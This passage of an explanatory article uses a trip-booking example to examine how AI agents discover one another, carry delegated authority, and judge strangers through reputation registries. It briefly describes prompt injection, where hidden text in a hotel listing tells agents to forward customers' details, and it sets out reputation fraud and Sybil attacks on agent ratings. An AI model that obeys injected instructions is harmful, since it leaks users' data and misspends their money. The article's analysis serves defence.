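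The NANDA index, which Ramesh Raskar of MIT and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the job among many parties. The index holds only small records, each linking an agent's identifier to a signed document stored elsewhere. The document contains details that change often, such as the agent's skills and current address, so a hotel can replace its booking software without updating the index. Companies can run their own registries and connect them to the shared one. The design resembles the internet's domain name system, which finds the server behind a site's name but holds none of the site's pages. Hannah's agent would still need a search service built on top of the index to find every agent that can book a quiet room in Trieste.

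Many alternatives exist. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, published by Agent Community, which promotes its own scheme, lists nine formats and services in the category of registries and descriptions alone. Until a few become standard, a hotel that wants every agent to find it may have to appear in several.

### Federation of Agents: search by meaning

In a search by meaning, Hannah's agent describes the job and the system looks for agents whose profiles resemble the description. It uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "a room away from the street" can match "quiet accommodation" although the two share no words.

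In Federation of Agents, which Giusti and colleagues built at the physics laboratory CERN, each agent publishes a profile called a "versioned capability vector". It contains an embedding of the agent's abilities, a compact list of specific skills, its resource needs and service guarantees, labels for the policies it complies with, an embedding of its rules of conduct, and a version number. An index finds the profiles closest to a task without comparing the task with every agent.

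The orchestrator then scores each candidate for each part of the task:

score = A × P × R × C

A is the similarity between the job and the agent's abilities. P is 1 if the agent has all the permissions the job requires and 0 if it lacks any. R falls as the gap widens between the resources the job requires and those the agent has. C is the similarity between the rules of conduct the job calls for and the agent's own. Three agents might score as follows, using invented numbers.

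| Agent | A | P | R | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel specialist, slow to respond | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| General travel agent, fast | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Best match, but not cleared to handle personal data | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The orchestrator weights these scores by each agent's performance and picks the assignment with the highest total, within limits on capacity and team size. One missing policy permission rules an agent out, but a resource mismatch only lowers its score. As written, R depends on the size of the gap and not its direction, so if a job allows ten seconds, an agent that takes two loses as much as one that takes eighteen. R covers resources such as delay, bandwidth and memory, and the formula has no term for the price of a room.

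The bigger weakness for a network of strangers is that agents publish their own profiles. An agent that falsely claims a permission gets P = 1. Giusti and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also list the risk that the system overlooks agents with unusual abilities until it has enough data on their work.

To split a task, the orchestrator asks suitable agents to propose the parts and which parts must wait for others. It merges the proposals into one plan and checks that no part ends up waiting for itself. For the trip, the searches for flights and rooms could run at the same time, and payment would wait for both.

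Several agents can work on the same part in a cluster. They exchange drafts and criticism for a set number of rounds, and after each round, they vote on whether to stop. If they can't agree in time, the orchestrator gives the part to another agent or takes the highest-scoring draft. Clusters have only three to five members because communication grows with the number of pairs.

Giusti and colleagues tested Federation of Agents on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 medical conversations from OpenAI. A language model grades each answer against criteria that doctors wrote, and the average score falls between 0 and 1. Federation of Agents scored 0.13. The paper calls this a 13-fold improvement on the best single agent (tenfold in its conclusion), which implies that the single agent scored about 0.01. With a baseline so close to zero, rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 8 to 27,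 so the absolute gain of about 0.12 is more informative. That gain is over small models. The best model scored 0.32 on the same set when OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025.

Little of this tests search by meaning. The full system also had several agents revise one another's drafts, which could raise the score no matter how the orchestrator chose them. Agents assigned at random, the most relevant comparison, did markedly worse, which suggests the matching helps, at least among agents that one team set up and that have no reason to lie about their skills.

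### Asking for bids

Federation of Agents compares profiles before it contacts anyone about a job. In the Contract Net Protocol, published by Reid G. Smith in 1980, agents bid for work. An agent with a job to assign, called the manager, announces a short description of it, the conditions for bidding, what a bid should contain and a deadline. Agents that qualify and have capacity send bids. The manager awards a contract to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can divide the job and announce the parts, becoming the manager for those parts.

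A bid can include current details that a profile lacks. A hotel's agent can offer four rooms cheaply because they are still empty for 13 May, whereas its profile only shows that it rents rooms. But bidding takes a lot of communication. An announcement to 100 hotels can bring back 100 bids, and all 100 hotels learn of the friends' plans whether they bid or not. Smith designed the protocol for machines that were working on a common problem, so a manager could trust the bids it received, but a hotel in Trieste may bid low and add charges later.

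The basic pattern has lasted. FIPA adopted a version of it, and agents in Mycelium and in Zhang and colleagues' design also respond to posted or broadcast tasks. A2A's core operations don't include an auction, but Hannah's agent can run one by opening a separate task with each of several hotels to request a quote, then opening a booking task with the winner.

However, A2A doesn't specify what a quote commits the hotel to. A completed task with a price of €85 in its artifact could be a firm offer or an estimate. In the Contract Net, a bid followed by an award made a contract, so both sides knew when they were bound. Developers can add such a rule to A2A through an extension, which an agent declares on its card and can require its clients to use. The extension only works between agents whose developers have adopted it.

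### When a valid message fails

Two agents can interpret the same field differently. Suppose Hannah's agent sends the broker a request with a "deadline" of 30 April, meaning that the friends must be able to cancel free of charge until then. The broker's agent takes it as the date by which the friends want a booking, and on 29 April it reserves three non-refundable rooms. The message is valid because the A2A specification allows any well-formed data in this part of a message and does not define a field called "deadline". The task ends as "completed", and neither side's records show an error.

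Even if everyone agreed on what the deadline is for, its exact time could still be unclear. If the broker's server uses Singapore time, 30 April ends six hours earlier on the server than in Trieste.

Differences of format are much easier to catch. If Hannah's agent sends a request without a version number, A2A treats it as version 0.3, and a broker's agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error, so a developer can see that something needs fixing. Such mismatches are likely for a while, because the software toolkits do not all change at once. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did.

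Language models make differences of meaning rarer but harder to notice. A model that misreads a word like "deadline" usually settles on a plausible meaning and carries on, whereas older software with no rule for the field might have stopped. Handoffs can go wrong even between agents with the same owner, as they did in Yang and Shi's customer-service team.

More precise fields would help, such as "free cancellation until" with a time and time zone. The broker's agent could also pause the task at "input required" and restate the terms before it books: three single rooms, €85 a night, no refund after today. This adds one exchange and would have exposed the mistake about 30 April. But if Hannah's agent had misunderstood her request, it would check the terms against that misunderstanding and approve them. For a booking that nobody can reverse, the restatement should go to Hannah herself.

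## How does an agent prove whose authority it carries?

Suppose Wen offers to pay for all three rooms in Trieste and collect the others' shares later. He tells his agent it may spend up to €900 on rooms from 13 to 16 May. When a broker's agent asks a hotel to hold three rooms for him, the hotel can't tell from the request whether Wen agreed to any of this, and a signed agent card wouldn't settle it.

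### Four separate claims

The request makes four claims, and the hotel may have good evidence for one and none for the others.

| Claim | In this case | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting | The copy of the agent that works for Wen | A secret key that only this copy holds |
| Who runs it | The company that sells the agent | The company's registration with the booking service |
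| For whom it acts | Wen | A statement that Wen has signed |
| What it may do | Book rooms for up to €900 on fixed dates | A permission that lists these limits |

Authentication means confirming who or what somebody is, while authorisation means deciding what they may do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that the two are independent. Knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to grant it, and a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. She also distinguishes a piece of software from a particular running copy, or instance. Millions of people may use the same product, so the hotel can't identify Wen from the product's name alone.

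Existing systems support these claims unevenly. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* covers a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed governments' digital identity systems. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The hotel most needs to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority, but the means to do so were still "to be built".

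### Passwords and access tokens

The quickest way to let an agent act is to give it its user's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, calls sharing credentials this way the most pressing security threat to AI agent systems today. If Wen's agent logs in to a booking site with his password, the site can't distinguish the agent from Wen, so it can't set a lower spending limit for the agent or establish after a dispute which of them made the booking.

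Some products hide the password from the agent. According to 1Password's account in Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*, its tool for Anthropic's Claude asks the user to approve a login and then fills in the page itself, so the model never sees the password. This protects the password, but the site still receives what looks like an ordinary login by Wen.

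OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to read your calendar" screens, lets an agent use an access token instead of a password. Wen logs in to the booking site himself and sees what the agent is asking to do. If he agrees, the site issues the token, a string of characters that permits certain actions for a limited time. The agent attaches it to each request, and Wen can cancel it without changing his password.

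Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In August 2026, the American standards agency NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. It warns that developers often leave long-lived tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief can copy them. Demonstrated Proof of Possession ties a token to a secret key that stays with the agent. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief can't use a copied token without it.

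### Authenticated delegation, step by step

An ordinary access token is meant for one service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for any service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions it needs. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, OAuth's login layer, and uses three tokens.

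Wen first logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms its users' identities to other sites. The provider issues an ID token with information about him, as it does for everyday logins. Wen then registers his agent with the provider, which the agent's maker could automate. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. Finally, Wen signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can also give an address where services can check whether he has withdrawn the permission. The hotel verifies Wen's signature and the two identity tokens, then checks whether the request falls within the permission he gave.

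South and colleagues illustrate how an agent-ID token could help with the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal under a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's records, including a video it can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its caveat. If the agent's credentials had stated that it could process only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. But such a description can go out of date. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change but its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

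Ordinary software can enforce a permission only if it is precise, but people give instructions in everyday language. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the user reviews. If Wen writes "somewhere quiet in Trieste, 13 to 16 May, no more than €900", software can enforce the city, the dates and the sum, while "quiet" remains guidance for the agent. The proposal relies mainly on limits to the accounts, data and services an agent can reach, because those limits hold even if somebody tricks the model. The translation could still be wrong, and Wen could miss the mistake. South and colleagues leave testing this step to future work.

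The drawbacks of this design are that Wen may have to sign in for each service and that the OpenID provider can see which services his agent uses. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative or a complement. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that its holder keeps and presents directly, so the hotel can check it without relying on one central provider. The hotel still has to know which key belongs to the signer. A decentralised identifier can help, because it leads to a document listing its owner's public keys and doesn't depend on an account with a particular provider. Some systems record these identifiers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Anyone can create such an identifier, though, so it doesn't prove that its owner is a hotel. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, see a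 role for blockchains in recording identities and permissions, but acknowledge that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its use of a tool is safe.

### One budget, three hops

Wen's permission now has to pass from him to his agent, then to the broker's agent and then to the hotel's. Eichholtzer recommends that every grant of authority record who gives it, on whose behalf, who receives it, what it allows, whether it is still valid and whether the recipient may pass it on. The grants for the trip could look like this:

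| Hop | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wen to his agent | Search, reserve and pay | Rooms in Trieste, 13 to 16 May, €900 in total; may pass on searching and reserving, but not paying; valid for a week |
| Wen's agent to the broker's agent | Search and reserve | The same city and dates; €810 in total; free cancellation only; may pass on reserving to one hotel; valid for a day |
| Broker's agent to the hotel's agent | Reserve | Three rooms at this hotel for €765; free cancellation only; may not pass anything on; valid for an hour |

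An agent can pass on less authority than it received but should never pass on more. The broker's agent checks that Wen signed the first grant and that the agent presenting it holds the key named there. It also checks that the grant is still valid and allows Wen's agent to pass on the right to reserve. The hotel's agent checks the grant it received and the two before it, makes sure that none gives more authority than the one before, and then holds the rooms.

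Payment is handled separately. Wen's agent pays the hotel under the first grant, and Wen's card provider checks the amount and the purpose. The card provider has to check too because the hotel would have little reason to object if the broker's agent tried to give it the right to charge Wen's card. The broker never has the right to pay, so a thief who takes over its agent can't spend the budget directly.

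An agent that has the right to reserve but not to pay can still cost its user money. If the broker's agent accepts a non-refundable rate or a no-show fee, Wen may owe the hotel hundreds of euros before his agent has paid anything. The second and third grants therefore require free cancellation.

A chain of shrinking grants doesn't by itself limit the total. If Wen's agent gives two brokers the right to reserve rooms for up to €810 each, both chains are valid and the friends could end up with €1,620 of reservations. Two payments that arrive at once can also each pass a check against €900, so someone has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that sets the amount aside against the overall limit before it issues a credential for a single transaction. The paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed approval to the contents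 of a transaction, so an approval for €765 at one hotel wouldn't be valid at another.

Suppose one of Joe's hospital appointments moves to 14 May. Wen tells his agent to withdraw the broker's grant, but the broker's agent has already passed on the right to reserve. In Beyer (2026), *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, withdrawing one step of a chain invalidates all the later ones, so the hotel's grant would lapse too. However, the paper doesn't define how the hotel learns of the withdrawal. The hotel could check the grant's status just before confirming, but if it didn't, it could keep reserving rooms until its one-hour grant ran out. Someone would also have to cancel any reservation the hotel had already made, because withdrawing the grant doesn't undo it.

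All this assumes that the hotel accepts whoever vouches for Wen's key. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that when an agent calls on another organisation, that organisation and the agent's own generally have no prior agreement covering the interaction. A federated network can solve this in advance by listing the issuers that all members accept. In an open environment, the hotel may verify every signature in the chain and find that the chain ends at the key of someone it knows nothing about.

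### The confused deputy

Even a valid chain of permissions can fail if an agent uses the wrong authority for a request. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an early case involving a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without access to the billing records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it had used its own rights to do something for a user who lacked them.

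The broker's agent could become a confused deputy too. Suppose it can change any booking the broker has made at the hotel. A stranger gives it Wen's booking number and asks it to put the rooms in the stranger's name. The stranger has no right to change the booking, but the broker's agent does. If the hotel checks only that the request comes from the broker, it will make the change, and every credential will be genuine.

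Language models make such mistakes easier to provoke, because an attacker doesn't need a programming error like the one in Hardy's compiler. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a hotel's description might contain a hidden instruction for agents to forward their customers' details.

The usual remedy is for the deputy to act with the requester's authority instead of its own. The hotel would require a grant covering Wen's booking before changing it, and the stranger couldn't supply one. The limits that South and colleagues recommend also reduce the damage, since a tricked agent can't spend more than its budget, but they don't prevent misuse within it. If hidden text leads Wen's agent to choose a noisy hotel for €890, the payment still passes every check.

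### Why the original user disappears

The hotel can ask whether Wen authorised a change only if it receives his name or some reference to him, and after two hops it often doesn't. The hotel's system may be able to identify only the broker from the token it receives, and the broker's system may be able to identify only the company that runs Wen's agent. *oauth-ai-agent-instance* (2026) explains that when an AI platform uses OAuth, services receive only the platform's identifier, so all its agent sessions look like one customer. If Wen disputes the booking, the hotel's log shows the broker, the broker's log shows the company behind his agent, and only that company can connect the request to Wen. Even if each log is accurate, reconstructing the whole chain requires all three companies to cooperate.

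Records can also have gaps within one company. Aaron Parecki of Okta, which sells identity software, told SC Media that administrators can see an employee's login but usually not the token that an application grants to the employee's agent. SC Media's *No more blind trust* describes a remedy, promoted by Okta, that routes these grants through the employer's own login system. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem, but its remedy extends OAuth and is now an official extension of the Model Context Protocol, so other companies can use it.

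OAuth has had a standard way to exchange one token for another since 2020. The new token can name both the user and the agents that have acted along the way. However, naming them is optional, and services are not supposed to consider earlier agents when deciding what to allow. The server that issues the new token also has to trust the old one, which is easier within a company than between a broker and a hotel.

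### Where the standards stand

NIST's August post sets no requirements. It draws on responses to the agency's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which received about 650 replies by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Fisher and Galluzzo argue that companies can already do much of what is needed with existing standards. They say each agent should have its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. They also warn against asking people to approve everything, because users who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

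Fisher and Galluzzo are less confident about consumers' agents. A hotel has little control over Wen's agent and may not be able to tell it from Wen, especially if he has shared his password with it. They expect password sharing to continue unless the secure method is also easy. Galluzzo has since said that NIST will study consumer uses as well as those within companies.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the protocols themselves. Anyone can submit a document to it as an Internet-Draft. An individual draft has no formal standing and expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Beyer's architecture, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* and *oauth-ai-agent-instance* are all individual drafts. They help explain the problem, but a company that follows one is not following an IETF standard.

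Two IETF working groups do most of the work on this question. The OAuth group deals with permissions, and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) deals with the identity of running software. Speakers at a WIMSE meeting in June 2026 argued that agents are just another kind of running software and can use existing standards. According to the OAuth group's minutes, its members asked that month whether they could leave agent identity entirely to WIMSE. In July, WIMSE aimed to finish its draft on credentials before the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. Brian Campbell's view, according to WIMSE's July notes, is that WIMSE is for use inside a trust domain, such as one company's systems, and OAuth is for use outside it. Under that division, OAuth would handle most of the links between members of a federated network. The two groups held a joint session at IETF 127, where, Flanagan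 reports, participants were still discussing how to distinguish a piece of software from one of its instances.

A third effort, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), addresses the missing records. It proposes common records that would show who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way, even when several organisations were involved. The IETF declined a request for a session on 6 July 2026, but AUDIT did get one at IETF 127. This was a "birds of a feather" session, in which participants discuss a subject before the IETF decides whether to set up a working group. Work on a common standard for tracing an agent's authority across companies is therefore at a very early stage.

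### Identifying agents without tracking people

Better records may also make it easier to track the people behind the agents. Flanagan worries that services could use an agent's identifier to link a person's activities in different parts of life. Suppose Joe's agent uses the same identifier at a hospital, a pharmacy and a travel broker. Anyone who could combine their records might work out why he can't travel on certain weekends. Companies already track people across websites, but an agent's requests can reveal more. In Flanagan's example, a list of airline sites shows that someone is thinking of flying, while an agent might be told to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out.

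Delegation tokens could add to the problem. South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal in the token, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. The service could also learn from that summary why Joe wants a flexible ticket.

Their main reply to the privacy objection is selective disclosure, which lets a credential's holder reveal only the parts that a particular service needs. A hotel giving a quote may need to know that an accepted issuer vouches for the customer, but it doesn't need Wen's name. Only the hotel the friends choose has to learn their names, at check-in. The spending limit needs the same care, because a hotel that sees "up to €810" has a good idea of what it can charge.

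Hiding a name doesn't always prevent tracking. If Wen's agent shows the same key or signature to two hotels, the hotels can compare records and recognise the agent. An agent can avoid this by using a different identifier for each service, a safeguard South and colleagues mention, but this makes the system more complex.

Privacy can also conflict with withdrawing permission quickly. If each hotel asks Wen's identity provider whether his permission is still valid, the provider learns which hotels his agent has contacted. The provider could instead publish a list covering thousands of permissions. Hotels could then download the list without revealing which permission they are checking. But a hotel that downloaded the list in the morning won't know if Wen withdraws his permission at noon.

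Privacy is hardest to reconcile with the audit trail, because investigators want to connect the steps that privacy rules are meant to keep separate. As one compromise, the hotel could keep a pseudonym that only Wen's provider can link to him, and the provider would reveal the link only in a dispute. The friends would have to trust the provider, and the network's members would have to agree on what counts as a dispute. Beyer's draft requires every action to be traceable to a responsible person without a global identifier, but doesn't specify how.

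## How can an agent judge a stranger?

Hannah's agent has found a small hotel in Trieste that none of the friends knows. The hotel's valid credentials show that it is a real business, allowed to rent out rooms. They don't show whether it honours its bookings, or whether a room it advertises as quiet faces a tram stop. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an Internet-Draft, would rate identity and behaviour separately. An agent could therefore have a high or low score for behaviour whether or not its identity had been cryptographically verified.

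### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six grounds on which one agent might rely on another. For the hotel, they could look like this:

| Ground | What it could mean here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claims | The hotel's agent card advertises quiet rooms | Nobody has checked them |
| Vouching by others | The tourist board signs a statement that the hotel meets its standards | The board may be careless, or its statement out of date |
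| Past conduct | Earlier guests' agents have rated the hotel | Ratings can be fake, and a new hotel has none |
| Money at stake | The hotel loses a €500 deposit if it turns the friends away | Somebody has to establish fault, and a fraud may be worth more than €500 |
| Proof of execution | Secure hardware attests which pricing software the hotel's agent ran | It is costly and covers only what a computer can check |
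| Limits | Hannah's agent shares no card details and pays on arrival | Some hotels will refuse |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough, and that requirements should increase with the possible harm. Looking up prices requires little more than the hotel's own description. A small, reversible payment requires a signed authorisation, a receipt and perhaps a small refundable bond. For high-stakes actions, they want technical proof and a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. A good reputation may move an agent up a list of candidates, but it should never replace any of these safeguards.

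Hu and Rong argue from how the mechanisms work and report no experiments. The proof and deposits they prefer also suit some services better than others. Proof could confirm that the hotel's agent calculated a price correctly, but not that the room is quiet. Deposits work by threatening the hotel with a loss. Hu and Rong suggest that repeated penalties would push agents towards safer behaviour, but a language model doesn't become more careful because its operator has lost €500. The hotel would have to change the model or its instructions.

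Reputation is a weaker guide for agents built on language models than for conventional software, because a prompt injection can subvert even an agent with a flawless record.

### Turning past conduct into a score

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats trust as a prediction of whether an agent will provide good service in future. The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail presented in 2002, makes such a prediction by counting good and bad jobs:

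score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula follows from two assumptions. Before an agent's first job, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After that, each job succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. An agent with success rate p then produces a given record of g good and b bad jobs with probability pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ. Weighting every possible p by this probability and taking the average gives the chance that the next job will be good:

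∫ pᵍ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵇ dp ÷ ∫ pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The weights form a curve called a beta distribution, which gives the system its name. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one.

| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 good, 0 bad | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 9/12 | 0.75 |
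| 2 good, 8 bad | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| 98 good, 0 bad | 99/100 | 0.99 |
| 98 good, 1 bad | 99/101 | 0.98 |

An agent with two good jobs and no bad ones gets the same score, 0.75, as an agent with eight good jobs and two bad ones, although two jobs are much weaker evidence. Under the formula's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the agent with ten jobs has a true success rate above 0.53. For the agent with two jobs, that threshold is only 0.37. Hu and Rong therefore recommend combining reputation with confidence intervals. The basic formula also ignores the order of the jobs, so an agent that failed the last two of its ten jobs scores the same as one that failed the first two. To address this, they recommend giving old ratings less weight.

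### Ways to cheat, and what the remedies cost

The formula assumes that each job has the same chance of success, independent of the others, but a dishonest operator can choose when the agent fails, change its name or invent customers.

The simplest trick is for an agent to change its name. An agent with two good jobs and eight bad ones has a score of 0.25, and registering again under a new name raises it to 0.50. This benefits any agent with more bad jobs than good ones, so a network might charge for new identities. If the better score would bring in €200 more profit, a fee above €200 removes the incentive. But an honest new guesthouse would have to pay the same fee before it had earned anything. A deposit that the network returns after twenty good jobs would cost the guesthouse less, though it would still need the cash up front.

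The network could also give newcomers a lower score. If every agent started with three imaginary bad jobs instead of one, the formula would become (good + 1) / (good + bad + 4). A newcomer would have 0.25 and the agent with the bad record 0.21, so that agent would gain little by taking a new name. But an honest newcomer would need eight flawless jobs instead of two to reach 0.75, and might struggle to get the first. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001) that distrust of newcomers is an inherent drawback of letting people change identity easily.

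A cheat can build up a good record before committing fraud. Suppose a broker's agent handles 98 honest bookings worth €50 each, then takes a €5,000 prepayment for a wedding party and disappears. Its score is 0.99 just before the fraud and 0.98 just after it. If the score is weighted by value, with every €50 counting as one job, the fraud counts as 100 bad jobs. The score falls to 99/200, or about 0.50, after the fraud, but it is still 0.99 when the wedding party decides to pay.

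To protect the wedding party, its agent would have to consider only bookings of a similar size. The broker has none, so it would get a newcomer's score of 0.50. An honest broker with the same 98 small bookings would also get 0.50, and might never win its first large one. A buyer can give such a broker a chance to prove itself by paying in stages, which limits the buyer's possible loss.

*AgentValve* (2026) criticises global reputation scores because they don't limit how much a buyer may lose. It bases a limit on the trust that agents extend to one another. If honest agents together extend €300 of trust to a group of unknown agents, the group can't raise that sum by adding a thousand fake members who trust each other. However, a newcomer needs an established agent to extend it some trust.

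Fake members can also distort ordinary ratings. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many identities that appear independent. Good ratings from fifty invented customers would raise the score of the agent with two good jobs and eight bad ones from 0.25 to 0.85. The usual defence is to count only ratings from several independent parties that the buyer has reason to believe. An honest newcomer then has to find customers among those parties, who may prefer hotels with established scores.

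A federated network can make several of these tricks harder because, unlike an open environment, it has a membership list. If each member has to be a registered company or a verified person, getting a new name requires a new company or another person's identity, and the network can count all of one member's ratings as a single opinion.

### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a public system for judging agents. The system has three registries and runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, and on compatible blockchains.

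The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses, which may include its A2A card. If Hannah's agent knows the hotel's token number, it can look up this file without asking any company for access.

The reputation registry stores ratings. Any account may rate an agent it doesn't own or operate. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and optionally a link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The registry can return the average rating from a list of reviewers, but whoever asks has to supply the list, and the registry doesn't calculate an official score.

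The validation registry is supposed to record independent checks of an agent's work. The agent names a validator and points it to the work, and the validator returns a result between 0 and 100. The validator might rerun a calculation with its own money at stake, or check evidence from secure hardware. In the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a project called AgentChain described one such check. A customer puts the payment in escrow, and the agent doing the work locks up a deposit and submits its result. If somebody disputes the result, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which settles who is right. AgentChain says this takes 11 rounds for four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This method wouldn't work for a complaint about street noise, because there are no calculation steps to check.

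The design has become more permissive since 2025. In a draft on Ethereum's standards site, ratings ran from 0 to 100, and an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. The deployed version has neither rule. The draft acknowledged that authorisation would only partly limit spam and that Sybil attacks would remain possible. The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust.

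The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, but without the validation registry. According to Uttam Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, the validation registry's developers withdrew it for rework, and it was still missing from the official deployment in September. The live registries therefore offer self-description and reputation, the two grounds for trust that Hu and Rong consider too brittle to rely on alone.

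Singh also points out that an owner can sell an agent's identity together with its good record. An AI developer objected in the *ERC-8004* thread that even without selling the identity, an operator can replace the agent's language model and keep the ratings, because the registered identity doesn't specify which model the agent uses.

### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. Many were placeholders, and only a small minority had a valid file listing at least one service.

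| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
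| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages in the second row correspond to roughly 12,000 agents, but fewer may work, because a listed service isn't necessarily a working one. About one in five registered agents had a rating. On Base, nearly four times as many agents had ratings as had a valid file listing a service, so many of the ratings can't have helped anyone choose a working agent.

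Few of the agents resembled a hotel or a travel broker. Among those with a usable description, about two thirds offered cryptocurrency trading or related financial services. The results are therefore better evidence about open registration and free-form ratings than about personal agents.

The ratings are hard to combine even if honest. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 "ratings" above 100 were revenue figures. A plain average of such numbers has no clear meaning, and one extreme value can dominate it. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

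Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop that attack but not a more modest one. An agent with a single rating of 80 reaches an average of 90 if a friend adds a rating of 100. For labels that appear to use this scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach 90. A rating cost about 0.3 cents on Base, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70, but that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

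These calculations assume that a buyer averages ratings from everyone, which the specification warns against. Choosing reviewers carefully would help, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge reviewers did not yet exist.

The Sybil figures are less certain than the counts. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts trace back to the same first source of money. One person with many accounts would produce this pattern, but so might an honest platform that funds accounts for its users. The evidence for automation is stronger in the largest groups, where reviewers went through long lists of agents and repeated the same scores and labels.

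Among agents that other reviewers had also rated, flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

They recommend fixed scales for each label, medians instead of averages, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also want ratings to refer to a real payment or task. This requirement would remove nearly all existing ratings, and an operator could still pay his own agent through a second account. It would make each fake rating more expensive, particularly if larger payments carried more weight, but agents that do small jobs would then find it harder to build a reputation.

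An honest agent can also lose the benefit of its record by moving to another blockchain, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. An agent with a good reputation on Base has no reputation when it first registers on another. For agents registered on several blockchains, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores on the different blockchains.

### Do language models trust other agents too readily?

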